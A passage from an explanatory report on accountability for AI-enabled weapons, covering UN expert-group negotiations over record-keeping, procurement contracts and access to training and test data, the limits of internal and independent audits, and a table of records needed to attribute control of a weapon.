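All four terms were gone from the report the group adopted. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text, and noted that references to design and development had also been removed. The head of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the meetings in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that investigators would now have less information to work with after an accident. When presenting the report the following week, the Chair stressed what remained, including a requirement that people can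 understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript. It is hard to understand a weapon's effects without test results, so the requirement may indirectly bring back some records. States could also restore the terms under the expert group's new mandate for 2027 and 2028.

### What the contract lets a ministry see

International rules require so few records that a ministry's access to records depends largely on what it buys. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined military AI procurement in a 2026 report. According to the briefing notice published by UNODA (2026), states conduct legal reviews and assurance (the checks that give them grounds to trust a system) during procurement, and they are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster. SIPRI wants states to use those changes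 to implement their legal obligations and policy commitments.

A ministry that buys a finished commercial product saves years of development but may have less access to the product's training and testing records. The company has already chosen the training data and run the tests, and it may offer the same licence to every customer. If the contract requires only that the company deliver working munitions, the company has no contractual duty to hand over the labelling instructions or the results of failed tests.

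American contracting rules distinguish between the government's right to use technical data and the company's obligation to deliver them, so the Pentagon may have extensive rights in a file that it never ordered and does not possess. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that a lack of technical data was one obstacle keeping the military from taking over more of the F-35 fighter's maintenance from contractors. Missing data would be a worse problem with a learned model, since mechanics can at least take an aircraft apart and measure it.

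A few contract clauses would have made a large difference for the invented munition. The contract could have let ministry staff inspect the training images at the company's premises and run their own tests. It could have required raw results as well as a summary, and forbidden any update without a note stating what had changed, why, and the effect on error rates. It could also have required the company to deposit each version with a third party, so that the evidence would survive if the company went bankrupt. All this costs money, and a small country that buys 50 munitions from a foreign supplier may lack the bargaining power to insist on these terms.

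Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure, since training data can be their most valuable asset and a ministry might leak it to a competitor. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye insisted in a statement, which the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, that nothing in the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The observer group IHLYI had asked states to consider due diligence and oversight for the software developers, data providers and other private firms involved. A contract can reconcile the two positions by letting a customer inspect material without the company handing it over.

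### Internal, governmental and independent audits

A record can exist without anybody having checked it. In an internal audit, a company or ministry examines its own work. Its staff know the system and can see almost everything, but they may be checking a colleague's work or delaying their employer's sale. Government auditors, such as an inspector general or a national audit office, are further removed from the work and often have legal powers to demand documents, but they belong to the state whose conduct they may have to criticise. Independent auditors in principle have no stake in the result, but they usually see only what somebody agrees to show them.

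Records and audits can fail even when the paperwork looks complete. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that its operators had found and controlled its dangers. BAE Systems had prepared it, QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave named the organisations and ten individuals. The government then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the ministry but separate from the teams that run aircraft programmes.

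The Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent and had access to the reports, so independence and access are not enough if an auditor does not do the work. An audit of the hypothetical munition should at least run the software on test objects that the company did not choose. The auditor could do this on a sealed computer, without seeing the code or the model's weights, and obtain a false-match rate that the company could not have made up.

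Secrecy is a stronger objection to public disclosure for weapons than for most products, because an enemy who knew a munition's target profile could disguise its own radars or use decoys to divert the munition. This is a good reason to withhold the threshold from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the official who approved it or the fact that nobody tested the update on weather radars.

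Governments don't always draw that line honestly. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The government refused, citing national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed nothing of substance about the equipment. If the judges had read it in private, they could have protected any secrets and still learned why the men died.

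Arms control offers a model for inspections between states that protect sensitive information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation. Inspectors of autonomous weapons could work under similar terms, perhaps verifying a software version and its test results without copying either. However, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect may achieve little unless states are willing to use it.

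### The records needed to attribute control

The list below combines the rules above with what an investigator would need to decide which of the candidate agents controlled a weapon. No treaty, policy or standard contains this list. "Binding" means law, "policy" means a government's instructions to its own staff, and "voluntary" means that nobody has to comply. Contracts can make any of these records mandatory for a supplier.

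| Record | Who holds it | Agent it bears on | Rule that requires it, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions, and the ministry's reports on how it met them | Legislature and ministry | Legislature | Binding in the United States for some reports; otherwise national practice |
| Specification, with a limit on false matches | Ministry and company | State and company | None for the limit |
| Sources of the training data, and instructions to labellers | Company and its suppliers | Company | Policy: the Pentagon's traceability principle, in general terms |
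| Test results, with the number and kind of objects | Company or test centre, with a copy at the ministry | Company and state | Policy: Directive 3000.09 requires the testing |
| Legal review, with the software version and any restrictions | Ministry's lawyers | State | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I, but only the determination, not a published or written record |
| Each update: what changed, who changed it, why, and the new error rates | Company, with a copy at the ministry | Company and state | Policy: Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after some changes |
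| Acceptance form, with the official's name and the error rate they accepted | Ministry | State | Policy: American senior reviews and JSP 936 identify responsible officials, but not the error rate |
| Proof that the commander received the current figures | Ministry and command | State and command | None specific; IHL's duty to take precautions makes it advisable |
| Orders, search area and time limits, tied to a software version | Command | Command | None international; military practice varies |
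| Log of what the weapon detected, how it scored each object and which version it ran | Command, with technical help from the company | Command and company | None international; the AI Act's logging duty excludes purely military systems |
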